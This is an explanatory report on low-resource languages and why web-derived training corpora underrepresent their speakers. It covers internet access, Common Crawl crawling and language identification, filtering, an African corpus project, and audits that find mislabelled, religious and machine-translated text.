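# Low-resource languages and the representativeness of training data from regions with limited internet access

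## What makes a language low-resource and a body of text representative

A low-resource language has little usable digital text, speech or tooling for training language models, however many people speak it. Most languages are low-resource. Hettiarachchi, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the Second Workshop on Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* that about 7,000 languages are spoken and that most research on language technology deals with roughly 20 of them. Other terms for low-resource languages include resource-poor, low-density and less computerised languages.

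The shortage matters because language models, the programs behind chatbots and much current translation software, learn from text that developers take mostly from the public web. A language may have very little text online, and that text may come from an unrepresentative group of its speakers. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reports both problems for languages such as Swahili and Burmese. The two problems need separate treatment because adding more text may not make it more representative.

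### How a model learns from a corpus

A corpus is a collection of text or speech that developers use to train or test a model. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model takes in a run of tokens and predicts the next one. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. It repeats this over the whole corpus. Because nobody supplies a grammar or a dictionary, a model's ability in Somali comes from the Somali text in its corpus or from cross-lingual transfer, which is improvement in one language from training on another.

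*Goldfish* (2024) trained small single-language models for 350 languages, and its results give a sense of how much text a model needs. A model trained on 5 megabytes of text continued the words "Goldfish are" with "a few years of the most of the most". With 1 gigabyte, two hundred times as much, the continuation was "a species of fish that are found in the sea". This is grammatical but false, because goldfish live in fresh water.

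Pretraining needs only raw text. Fine-tuning trains a trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often made up of examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as the emotion in a message or the translation of a sentence. Labelling costs money. In *Low-resource High-Impact*, Artemova, Burchell and colleagues (2026) budget for sorting 1,000 short texts by emotion, with five people judging each text and the majority deciding. The five also judge 100 texts with known answers, which are included to catch careless work. This brings the total to 5,500 paid judgements for a dataset that is small by the field's standards.

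### Why the number of speakers does not settle it

Dutch has around 29 million native speakers, about 1.6 times as many as Somali, which has around 18 million. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) reports 2 million Wikipedia articles in Dutch, more than 300 times the 5,500 in Somali. Two large catalogues of language datasets held 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali.

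Joshi and colleagues turned such comparisons into a taxonomy that researchers still use. It sorts languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data each has. They measured labelled data by counting datasets in the two catalogues, and unlabelled data by counting Wikipedia pages. They counted each dataset as one unit whatever its size, reasoning that tasks differ too much for a common measure. A translation system, for example, needs millions of examples, while a question-answering system may need a hundred thousand.

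| Class | Name | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labels | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Fijian |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too few labels | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Afrikaans |
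| 4 | Underdogs | Much raw text, fewer labels than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, German |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages in the table, which together have about a billion speakers. The table covers only 2,485 languages, and most of the roughly 4,500 it omits would presumably also be in class 0.

These measures are rough. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that Wikipedia is the wrong place to count raw text and that Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages used to build many training corpora, would be a better guide, provided that software labels each page's language correctly. Some of the classifications also look odd. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which restates the classes, gives Slovene and Sinhala as examples of class 0. Slovene is the state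 language of a European Union member and has its own newspapers and universities, so its place beside Dahalo probably reflects gaps in the counting more than the condition of the language.

A newer proposal, *Low-resource language* (Valentinelli, 2026), keeps four established criteria about a language's position in the world and adds a fifth about its position in the training data. A language is high-resource only if it holds a dominant or co-dominant share of a given model's pretraining text. Languages with a marginal share are "few-resource" if they have strong institutions and "low-resource" if they don't. German and Italian are both few-resource in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, although the taxonomy from the same year classes German as a Winner.

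Measuring a language's share of the training data catches something the older scheme misses, since a well-documented language can still make up very little of what a model learned from. But share is an awkward measure of scarcity, because doubling the English in a corpus lowers the German share even though the amount of German stays the same. The test also requires figures that many companies don't disclose, a trend that Valentinelli acknowledges. And it gives less weight to whether a developer can get more data, which is the difference that matters most to speakers of small languages. More German text is easy to find, but there may be hardly any more in Dahalo, one of the Left-Behinds. The absolute amount of usable data is a better test of that difference.

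### Where the missing text is

Text in a language can be hard to obtain for three different reasons. Some languages have little or no written tradition, so building a corpus has to begin with recording people and transcribing what they say. Others have books, newspapers or letters that exist only on paper, which need scanning and character-recognition software that can read the script. In others, the material is already digital but unpublished, in phone messages, radio archives or ministry files that web crawlers cannot reach, and the obstacle is privacy, permission or money.

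A language can be in all three situations at once. *LIMBA* (2024), which proposes tools for preserving endangered languages, describes the data for these languages as scarce and fragmented, with few written or digital resources. A count of web pages cannot distinguish the three situations, because it is low both for a language that nobody writes and for one whose speakers send each other thousands of messages a day.

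### Who is online

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, are online and 2 billion are offline (ITU, 2026). The regional figures below are a year older and come from ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025).

| Group | Share using the internet | Year |
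|---|---|---|
| Africa | 36% | 2025 |
| Arab States | 70% | 2025 |
| Asia-Pacific | 77% | 2025 |
| Europe, the Americas, Commonwealth of Independent States | 88–93% | 2025 |
| Men | 79% | 2026 |
| Women | 74% | 2026 |
| Urban residents | 82% | 2026 |
| Rural residents | 63% | 2026 |
| High-income countries | 93% | 2026 |
| Low-income countries | 32% | 2026 |

The difference between the two years' figures does not measure growth alone, because ITU revises its old estimates with each edition. The 2025 edition put low-income countries at 23%, and the rise to 32% within a year is probably part growth and part revision.

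The gap in internet use between men and women is modest worldwide but wide in some places. If the two sexes were equal in number, women would make up 48% of internet users. ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) finds parity in Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States, so other regions account for the shortfall. Internet use also varies by age, with 86% of people aged 15 to 24 online, compared with 74% of everyone else.

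All these percentages use a broad definition of internet use. Our World in Data's *Share of the population using the Internet* (2026) counts anyone who used the internet in the last three months, on any device, so a farmer who borrowed a cousin's phone once in that period to check a price counts as online. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, uses a stricter measure that gives a lower figure for Africa. allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026) reports that mobile broadband reaches 92% of Africans, while 28% use mobile internet on a device of their own. The GSMA lists a lack of relevant local content among the barriers, alongside the price of devices and limited digital skills. The problem is therefore partly circular, since people have less reason to go online when little of the content is relevant to them, and people who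 stay offline don't add any.

Most internet use produces no public text, and people who do write in public may choose English or French over the language they speak at home. The share of speakers who contribute to a web corpus in their own language must therefore be smaller than any figure in the table, and no official statistic measures it.

### Representative of whom

Representativeness is how closely a corpus matches a stated population of speakers and their uses of the language. Nobody can judge it until someone has specified which speakers, dialects, topics and registers (levels of formality) the corpus should match, and whether it should match spoken or written language. A corpus of Swahili newspapers might match published Swahili news very well, but it would be a poor match for the way a rural herder describes a sick goat over the phone. A model for a veterinary helpline needs data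 that resembles the herder's speech.

Survey researchers have a name for the damage that missing people do. Coverage error is the error that arises when people who could not enter a sample differ from those who could. It has a simple formula. Let c be the share of speakers who are online. The true average for all speakers is then a mixture:

true average = c × online average + (1 − c) × offline average

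Subtracting this from the online average gives the error of a study that sees only online speakers:

online average − true average = (1 − c) × (online average − offline average)

Suppose 36% of a language's speakers are online, the same share as in Africa as a whole. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 70% of the online speakers and 20% of the offline speakers regularly mix English words into their sentences. The true rate among all speakers is 0.36 × 70% + 0.64 × 20%, or 38%. Online data alone would give 70%, which is 32 percentage points too high. That error is the offline share of speakers multiplied by the difference between the two groups' rates, or 0.64 × 50 percentage points.

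Collecting more data from the same group does not make the sample more representative. A random sample of 1,000 online speakers would usually land within about 3 points of 70%, and a sample of a million within a tenth of a point. The larger sample would be just as wrong about the language, but its smaller margin of error would make the estimate look much more certain.

The error in the formula shrinks only if the offline share falls or the difference between the two groups narrows. If 90% of speakers were online and the habits stayed the same, the error would fall to 5 points. If the two groups did not differ, the error would be zero, however few people were online. Low internet use therefore makes a large error possible but does not by itself prove that web text misrepresents a language. Whether the error exists depends on how offline speakers use the language, which web text cannot show.

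Survey researchers often correct unrepresentative samples by weighting, for example by counting each rural woman in the sample several times. For web text, this works to the extent that rural women who are online speak like rural women who are not. It also requires knowing who wrote each text, and web pages seldom give the author's sex, age or village. A corpus is also measured in words rather than people, so one website with a lot of text can outweigh a whole district.

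Better coverage has to come from speakers and material that the public web leaves out. One proposal for reaching them is federated access, which is any arrangement in which data stays with its holders and only computations on it, or their results, are sent between parties. Federated access could in principle draw on messages and archives that their holders will never publish, but, like the web, it would miss speakers who have no phone and no tie to any institution that holds data.

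## How web crawling and filtering lose text in small languages

A web page published in Luganda may never reach a training corpus. A crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links, first has to find it. Other software then extracts the text, labels its language, discards pages that look like junk and removes duplicates. Each stage works only on what the previous one passed on, so the losses multiply. In a hypothetical case where each of these five stages keeps 90% of a language's pages, 59% reach the corpus, compared with 8% if each stage keeps 60%.

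### Finding the page

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, releases a new crawl of the web about once a month, usually with more than two billion pages. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl data. A page that the crawler misses can therefore be missing from the training data of many models.

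The crawler does not visit every site it has seen a link to. In February 2026 it took pages from 45.5 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), while the map of links that Common Crawl built from that crawl and the two before it contained 288.6 million. Many of the others are probably dead or worthless, but the crawler still needs a rule for choosing. One measure it uses is harmonic centrality, which scores how close a site lies to the rest of the web:

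H(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x) over all other sites y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x. A hundred sites that link directly to x add 100 to its score. If the same hundred are each four links away, they add 25. The formula puts a site at a disadvantage if few others link to it, whatever its language. A Luganda news site may have loyal readers in Kampala but hardly any links from other sites.

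A crawl can also miss a page because it is too many links away from the crawl's starting points. Common Crawl describes one crawl that went at most six links out from the home pages of the top 60 million hosts and domains. Common Crawl also added a sample of 2 million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages. This helps those languages, but Common Crawl could presumably draw such a sample only for languages that its software already recognised.

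The crawler also skips sites whose owners ask it to stay out. One newspaper's refusal barely reduces the English text collected, but in a language with three online newspapers, it could remove a third of the news.

The most direct remedy is to give the crawler better starting addresses, known as seeds. When it announced its Web Languages Project, Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English and asked speakers of other languages to submit sites they knew. By the following September, 67 people had made 266 contributions, which added more than 4,700 addresses to the seed list, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). That is few compared with two billion pages, but the crawler can reach a whole site from one good address.

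### Getting the text out

Software next strips out the formatting code and keeps the words. This step loses the text of photographed notices and scanned posters, because their words are part of an image. Long documents may also lose their endings. Until March 2025, Common Crawl cut off downloads at 1 mebibyte, about a million bytes, and it has since raised the limit to 5 mebibytes. Text in a script such as Amharic's reached the old limit after fewer characters, because each character takes three bytes in the web's standard encoding, while an English letter takes one.

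The extracted text also includes menus and buttons. For a short Shona post on a site built with English software, it might contain forty words of Shona and sixty of English, mostly from labels such as "Related Articles" and "Post a Comment". Common Crawl's detector can return up to three languages for a page, but the published statistics count only the first. Common Crawl (2024) also notes that the detector receives only HTML pages, so a ministry circular or schoolbook in PDF gets no language label. For some languages, such PDFs may be among the longest texts online.

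### The language shares

Since 2018 Common Crawl has used a language identification tool called CLD2, which recognises 160 languages. The table gives its results for selected languages from three recent crawls.

| Language | Share of pages | Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| English | about 42% | January 2026 |
| Russian | 6.1% | September 2025 |
| Japanese | 5.2% | September 2025 |
| Polish | 1.7% | September 2025 |
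| Danish | 0.44% | September 2025 |
| All recognised African languages together | 0.057% | January 2026 |
| Gujarati | 0.0127% | August 2026 |
| Welsh | 0.0094% | September 2025 |
| Punjabi | 0.0074% | September 2025 |
| Amharic | 0.0046% | August 2026 |
| Māori | 0.0014% | September 2025 |
| Kalaallisut (Greenlandic) | 0.0009% | September 2025 |

The August figures come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report that copies Common Crawl's statistics. The report lists 122 language codes that each account for less than 0.1% of pages. The 1.7 billion figure in its title is less reliable because Keenable traced speaker numbers for only seven of those codes.

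In a crawl of 2.39 billion pages, Danish has roughly 35 times as many pages as Gujarati, although Danish has about 6 million speakers and Gujarati about 65 million. Māori has about 33,000 pages. A page with one sentence counts as much in these figures as a page with a whole novel.

A language that CLD2 can't identify has no recorded share of the crawl. Common Crawl's list of languages needing review marks seven as unrecognised, including Sardinian, Buginese (spoken in Indonesia) and Chokwe (spoken in Angola and neighbouring countries). Mandarin is also among the seven, probably because of mismatched language codes, since CLD2 does label Chinese. A page in Chokwe gets either no label or the wrong one, so a developer who selects Chokwe pages by label won't find it.

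Newer tools have labels for many more languages. GlotLID covers 1,665, and its developers trained it on text from Wikipedia, religious works, news sites and other sources, as *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) reports. They then built GlotCC, a corpus with text in more than 1,000 languages, by running GlotLID over pages already in Common Crawl's archive, without any new crawling.

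### How English pages swamp a rare language

Having more labels creates a new problem, because the software can apply any of them by mistake. Suppose a crawl holds 1 billion English pages, about as many as the January 2026 crawl did, and 10,000 pages in a rare language. A tool that recognises 90% of the rare-language pages correctly labels 9,000 of them.

It will also mistake some English pages for the rare language. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, measured GlotLID's false-positive rate at 0.006% on average across 1,351 languages. For a typical language, in other words, the tool wrongly applied the label to 6 in every 100,000 texts that were in some other language. At that rate, 1 billion English pages produce 60,000 false matches. Precision, the share of matches that are correct, is then:

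9,000 / (9,000 + 60,000) = 13%

About seven in eight of the pages labelled as the rare language are really English.

In a test with 300 lines in each of the 1,351 languages, the same tool would make 270 correct matches and about 24 false ones at these error rates, a precision of 92%. Precision is higher in the test because other languages outnumber the rare one by only 1,350 to 1, while on the web English alone outnumbers it by 100,000 to 1. To reach a precision of 90% on the web, the tool could make only 1,000 false matches, or one per million English pages, which is a sixtieth of GlotLID's average error rate.

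How often software mistakes English for another language depends on the language. It will rarely mistake English for Amharic, which has its own script, but Nigerian Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English and is easier to confuse with it. Software also mistakes other languages for English. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a tool to remove stray English lines from their data, they had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic because the tool misidentified too many genuine lines as English.

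Developers can raise the confidence threshold for accepting a language identification tool's label. This removes mislabeled pages, but it also removes correctly labeled ones, probably starting with those that are short, informal or in mixed languages.

### Testing the tools on real web pages

Developers usually test language identification on clean text, such as professional translations. CommonLID is a test set that instead uses text from the web, with 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. More than eighty volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, marked the parts of each page that were in a language they knew. Uzbek has 43,189 lines, but 31 varieties have 100 or fewer, including four with a single line each.

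Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran eight tools on it. The scores below are F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of genuine texts that the tool finds) and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. Each score is an average across languages, with every language weighted equally.

| Tool | Varieties covered, of 109 | F1 on those it covers | F1 on all 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
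| fastText | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
| Franc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

The last column gives a tool zero for every language it lacks, so it favors wide coverage, and GlotLID leads it. CLD2 leads the column before it, which ignores missing languages and so favors tools that attempt only the easier ones. The better choice depends on whether a developer needs a widely supported language such as Polish or a rarely supported one such as Chokwe.

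GlotLID scored 68.6 on web text, compared with 96.5 on FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences, and 93.0 on Bible text. The tests cover different languages, so web text doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is wide enough that a high score on clean sentences is a poor guide to how well a tool will sort a crawl.

General-purpose language models did not do better. On a sample pooled from all the test sets, GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, scored 91.8 on 76 widely supported languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5, but 66.6 on African languages, where GlotLID scored 90.6. Later models may have narrowed that gap, though running a large model over two billion pages would cost far more than running a small classifier.

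CommonLID's makers acknowledge that the way they chose pages limits the test. Speakers of a language such as Buginese would have had to read too many random web pages to find any text in it, so the team used fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID to pick out likely pages, and added text from an existing corpus that another tool had sorted. Volunteers never saw pages that all these tools had failed to recognise, and some ran short of pages in their language during the annotation events as a result. The test is therefore a poor guide to how tools handle the pages most likely to go missing, and their real recall on the web is probably lower than CommonLID suggests. The selection might also have skewed the results for the three tools used in it, although CLD2, which was not used, still scored highest on the languages it covers.

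Only 12.9% of the lines had more than one annotator. Disagreement on those lines was low, at 3.2%, and more than half of it was about which variety of Arabic a line was in. Burchell (2026) reports in *CommonLID Update* that a public leaderboard now compares nine systems on the test.

### Why religious pages get through

For most of the languages that a tool like GlotLID covers, the only training text is religious, usually a Bible translation. The tool learns which words and letter sequences tend to go with each label. If every example of a language comes from scripture, the tool cannot separate the features of the language from those of scripture. The words for "prophet" and "Lord" become evidence for the language, as do the spellings that one team of missionaries chose. A page of motorcycle adverts shares fewer of these features than a sermon in the same language, which will match strongly,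 so the adverts get a weak match or the label of a related language whose training text was more varied.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence from the developers of FineWeb2, a large multilingual corpus, that GlotLID is biased towards religious text when it sorts web pages. This bias can carry over to later tools, because a developer who trains a new one on the pages GlotLID selected will again have mostly religious examples.

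Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem because many of these languages have no text outside the training data. The test text is therefore also scripture, and a high score shows only that the tool recognises scripture. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently evaluate the tools meaningfully for the languages with the least data.

### Filters built for English

Web pages contain a lot of junk, including keyword lists, error messages and half-empty shop listings. Developers remove much of it with simple numerical rules, such as a minimum word count. A cut-off that suits English may work badly for another language. Zulu expresses "I love you" in a single word, *ngiyakuthanda*, so a 50-word minimum requires much more content from a Zulu page than from an English one. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which presents a corpus covering 2,282 languages, reports that average word counts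 vary between languages, and even between datasets and parts of a dataset, so a fixed threshold that works for one may not work well for another.

FineWeb2, from the AI company Hugging Face, keeps the same kinds of rule but tunes the thresholds separately for more than 1,000 languages, using statistics from text in each language. A Zulu page therefore has to look normal for Zulu. *DCAD-2000* objects that this tuning takes a great deal of computing and time. It instead treats cleaning as anomaly detection, using one method for every language to find documents whose measurements are unusual compared with the rest.

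Either approach needs a reliable sample of the language. If seven in eight pages under a label are really English, as in the example above, English looks normal and the genuine pages look like anomalies. Better filters therefore cannot make up for poor language identification, and may make its effects worse.

Some developers train a classifier to recognise good pages by giving it examples of them. Common Crawl describes a 2026 project that used machine-translated text to make up for a lack of such examples in six low-resource languages. However, a classifier trained on translations may prefer pages that read like translations.

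Removing exact duplicates does less harm, since a model learns little from a second copy of a page. Removing near-duplicates is riskier. If two pages share the same long English menu, the software can treat two different short posts in a small language as near-duplicates and delete one of them.

### What one African project recovered

The Data Science for Social Impact laboratory at the University of Pretoria runs AfirkaLLM, a project that builds open datasets and models for 40 African languages. *AfirkaLLM Part 1*, published in October 2026, describes where the project's text came from. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but Common Crawl identifies only 28 of them in its archive, and those 28 account for 0.057% of its pages.

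To seed the crawl, 85 contributors across 19 countries compiled 700 web addresses in 34 languages. The lab reports that the crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains, a 38-fold expansion in African domains, and held 343,000 more African-language pages than before. Pages in Setswana rose by 279%, in Sango by 259% and in Luganda by 160%.

The 38-fold figure may well measure how far the crawler travelled from the seed list rather than how much Common Crawl's coverage of African sites grew. A 38-fold increase to 15,561 domains must have started from about 410, a believable number of sites for a list of 700 addresses. The entire crawl had only about 1.3 million pages labelled as being in an African language, so more than 95% of the 28.75 million pages must have lacked such a label. Those pages were presumably in English, French, Arabic or Portuguese, or in African languages that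 CLD2 cannot recognise.

### How much of the growth came from the seeds

The lab compares the crawl before the campaign with the crawl after it, so anything else that changed in between is part of the result. One such change was the size of the crawl. The lab dates the crawl to late 2025, but the record share of 0.057% belongs to January 2026, when Common Crawl collected 2.3 billion pages, up from 2.16 billion in December. The arithmetic runs as follows:

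- January: 0.057% of 2.3 billion is about 1.31 million African-language pages.
- December: 343,000 fewer is about 968,000 pages, or 0.045% of 2.16 billion.
- At December's share, January's larger crawl would have held about 63,000 more pages than December's anyway.

That leaves about 280,000 pages. The share also varies between crawls for other reasons, and it had already reached about 0.048% in an earlier crawl. Measured against that share, January's gain is about 205,000 pages. The seeding, Common Crawl's own seed project and any new pages that speakers had published together probably account for 200,000 to 280,000 pages.

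The jumps in single languages are better evidence that the campaign worked. The crawl grew by about 6%, which cannot account for nearly four times as many pages in Setswana. But a language with few pages can also jump because the crawler happened to find one large site. Tracing each new page back to the address that led to it, or comparing seeded languages with similar unseeded ones, would give a firmer answer, but the lab's account includes neither. The seeding probably caused a good part of the growth, and the published share may understate its effect because CLD2 cannot count at least six of the 34 seeded languages.

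### From candidate pages to a corpus

The lab next ran the enlarged crawl through its own pipeline, AfriCC. From a shortlist of 892,000 pages, it kept the 109,062, about one in eight, on which two tools, AfroLID and GlotLID, agreed about the language. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to reduce false matches, since two tools are less likely to make the same mistake, but it also discards genuine pages. If each tool correctly identified 90% of the genuine pages and their errors were unrelated, only 81% would pass both, and AfroLID's score of 43.5 on CommonLID suggests that the true figure is lower. It is not known how many of the 783,000 rejected pages were genuine.

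The Data Science for Social Impact lab claims that much of the missing African text "was never missing" and had only been mislabelled. CommonLID shows that mislabelling is common, and GlotCC shows that a better tool finds languages that CLD2 cannot. But the lab does not report how many pages relabelling recovered, and the only filtering result it reports is an 88% cut.

AfriCC supplied only a small part of the final corpus. The lab added the best open collections it could find, including FineWeb2, GlotCC and Wikipedia, for a total of about 26.6 million documents. It removed roughly 9 million of these, a third of the total, as too short, which is a heavy loss for languages that people write mainly in brief posts and comments. It also removed roughly 1 million exact duplicates. That rule may have been too lenient, because several of the collections come from Common Crawl and can contain the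 same page, and copies that differ by one menu item are not exact duplicates.

The resulting corpus has 16.5 million documents and 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. The lab kept dialects separate and recorded each document's source and licence. The total is less than 1% of the trillions of tokens used to train a general-purpose model, and it is spread very unevenly across languages. Five languages account for two-thirds of the tokens, and two of them, Afrikaans and Swahili, account for about half. The 173 smallest languages, each with fewer than a million tokens, together make up 0.1% of the total. They average around 108,000 tokens each, about the length of one novel, and 86 of them have fewer than 10,000.

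The lab planned to offset some of this imbalance by changing how often each language appeared in training. It said three more instalments would follow in the days after the first, starting with the results of that experiment, but they do not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

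## What the remaining web text contains and who wrote it

A page in a training corpus may be labeled with the correct language and still teach a model little about how people use that language. It might be text that a bot generated from a template, a chapter of the Bible, or an article machine-translated from English. Researchers can't identify such pages from token counts, so they audit corpora by reading a sample.

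### What readers have found

For the audit *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages well. The volunteers read about 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora in five public collections. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences, and in 87, fewer than half the lines were usable. The marking was generous, since single words and menu labels in the right language counted as correct. However, a sample of 100 lines can miss rare text, so up to about 3% of the lines in some of those 15 corpora may have been real sentences.

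African languages were among the worst affected. In mC4, a collection drawn from Common Crawl, much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. Developers missed such errors partly because they judged each collection as a whole.

| Collection | Correct text, each language weighted equally | Correct text, each sentence weighted equally |
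|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% |
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% |

Eight large languages supply more than 63% of the sentences in mC4, and their text is nearly perfect, so a random sample of the whole collection looks clean. The audit concentrated on the smallest languages in each collection, so its averages across languages are probably lower than a full count would give.

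Kreutzer and colleagues also tried to repair the noisiest parts of CCAligned with a stronger language identification tool. In the Lingala corpus, it raised the share of lines in the right language from 8% to 80% but cut the total from about 22,000 sentences to 3,000.

Developers have since built larger collections with better tools, but the text for some small languages is still as poor. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) applied the same method to Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Only 12% of its sample from HPLT 3.0, a collection released in 2025, was correct. Much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. An older collection, Glot500, has about a fifth as many Lombard examples, but 45% of that sample was acceptable. If the samples are typical, HPLT has roughly 190,000 usable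 examples and Glot500 roughly 150,000, so most of HPLT's additional examples are unusable.

### An AI agent reads Slovak

Slovak has about five million speakers and a standard written form, but its web text has a different problem. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. They gave an AI agent tools to query the corpus, let it read up to 300 documents per run, and asked it to look for systematic defects without telling it what to expect. For each defect, the agent wrote a rule to select the affected documents. A native speaker then judged a sample of those documents without knowing which rule had selected them.

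The agent's largest find was a content farm of machine-generated pages on two free hosting domains. It accounted for 1.4 million documents, 5.3% of the total, but 12.3% of the words because its pages were unusually long. In one crawl from early 2023 it supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents. The speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages from the farm to be defective, compared with 2 of 25 pages drawn at random from the whole corpus. FineWeb2's filters had let the farm through because its pages looked clearly Slovak and did not appear to be duplicates.

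The speaker's labels supported six of the agent's seven findings. The seventh was that a group of sites contained machine-translated text, but only 1 of 14 sampled pages was defective. Finding the farm did not require the agent, since three of four simpler methods, in which the same AI model read 300 preselected documents without tools, also pointed to it. For less than $3 a run, the agent added an exact count and a rule that anyone can apply to the next crawl. The margins of error are wide because one speaker judged 12 to 21 pages per finding. The study also did not measure how much of each defect the rules missed.

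Even so, the Slovak and Lombard audits together suggest that the problem changes as a language gains text. The corpus for a language with little text fills up with pages in other languages. Once more text is available, the pages are usually in the right language, but a sizeable share of them may not have been written by people.

### Scripture

For the smallest languages, genuine, correctly labelled text is often religious. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) has a separate corpus for each script a language is written in. In 1,320 of its 1,868 corpora, more than half the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites, and the Bible accounted for most of these. Language identification tools trained on scripture inflate the religious share, so the web itself may be less religious than the corpus.

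A translation project for Tangkhul, a language of north-east India, shows what text a developer has left to work with. The dataset behind *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) starts with about 31,000 rows of Bible verses, roughly the length of the whole Bible, and then adds stories and conversation. The paper acknowledges that religious text differs substantially from conversation and news in vocabulary, register and sentence structure. Bible verses cannot teach a model the words for modern things such as vaccination cards or phone credit.

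Scripture also adds less variety than the number of languages suggests. One collection of parallel Bibles covers more than 1,000 languages, but each Bible is a translation of the same book, usually by a small team, so the collection doesn't show what speakers would have chosen to write about.

### Machine translation

Small languages also have a large amount of web text that originated in English. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) took 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages and grouped those that were translations of one another. Of the translated sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups spanning at least three languages.

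Sentences in the ten languages with the least data belonged to groups of translations spanning 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data. This suggests machine translation, since few people pay human translators to put a web page into eight languages. Sentences in eight or more languages also scored lower on an automatic measure of translation quality, averaging 68.3 compared with 74.5 for sentences in two languages.

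Topics also differed with the number of languages a sentence appeared in. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by subject, and the share they classed as conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% among sentences in two languages to 40.1% among those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues looked up some of the sentences in this category and found that most came from low-effort articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They infer that publishers wrote the articles in English and machine-translated them in bulk to earn advertising revenue. A model may therefore learn a small language partly from faulty translations of articles that were not written for its speakers.

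The evidence is weaker for the claim that machines wrote most of the web in these languages. The quality scores covered only language pairs among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and the team could not calculate what share of all text was translated for the 36 smallest languages. The sentence-matching software also favours machine output over human translation, which would inflate the result. But the crawls ended in February 2020, before chatbots made bulk text even easier to produce, so the machine-written share has probably risen since. Languages that no translation system supports would not have been affected.

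### Wikipedia editions without writers

Developers often treat Wikipedia as a clean alternative to the wider web. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues tested this in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) by running every non-English edition through filters meant for ordinary web pages. The filters removed text in the wrong script and duplicate or near-duplicate articles. This eliminated 29% of documents but only 12% of characters, because most of the rejected articles were short.

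The Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, had 6.1 million articles, and bots had created an estimated 99% of them. The filters removed 80% of the articles. They also removed almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition's 33,819 documents, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". Earlier research that Tatariya and colleagues cite found that non-native speakers had apparently written much of the Yorùbá and Twi editions, leaving out accent marks that readers need.

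These findings also affect the taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues, which relied on counts of Wikipedia pages. It placed Cebuano among the Rising Stars, largely because a bot had inflated the language's page count. But a small edition can be good. Tatariya and colleagues put 113 languages from the taxonomy's two lowest classes in their top tier for quality, probably because committed volunteers look after those editions. Their filters cannot detect a fluent machine translation that appears only once, so some of these editions may be worse than they look.

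### Dialects and mixed languages

Text by real speakers can still leave out much of a language. Lombard has no official spelling, and its writers use several systems, most of which belong to either the western or the eastern dialects. Signoroni and Rychlý sorted the usable examples by spelling and found that western systems dominated in almost every dataset. In the FLORES+ test set, about 60% of the sentences used western spellings and about 15% eastern ones. OLDI Seed, a carefully made training set with almost no errors, had no eastern text.

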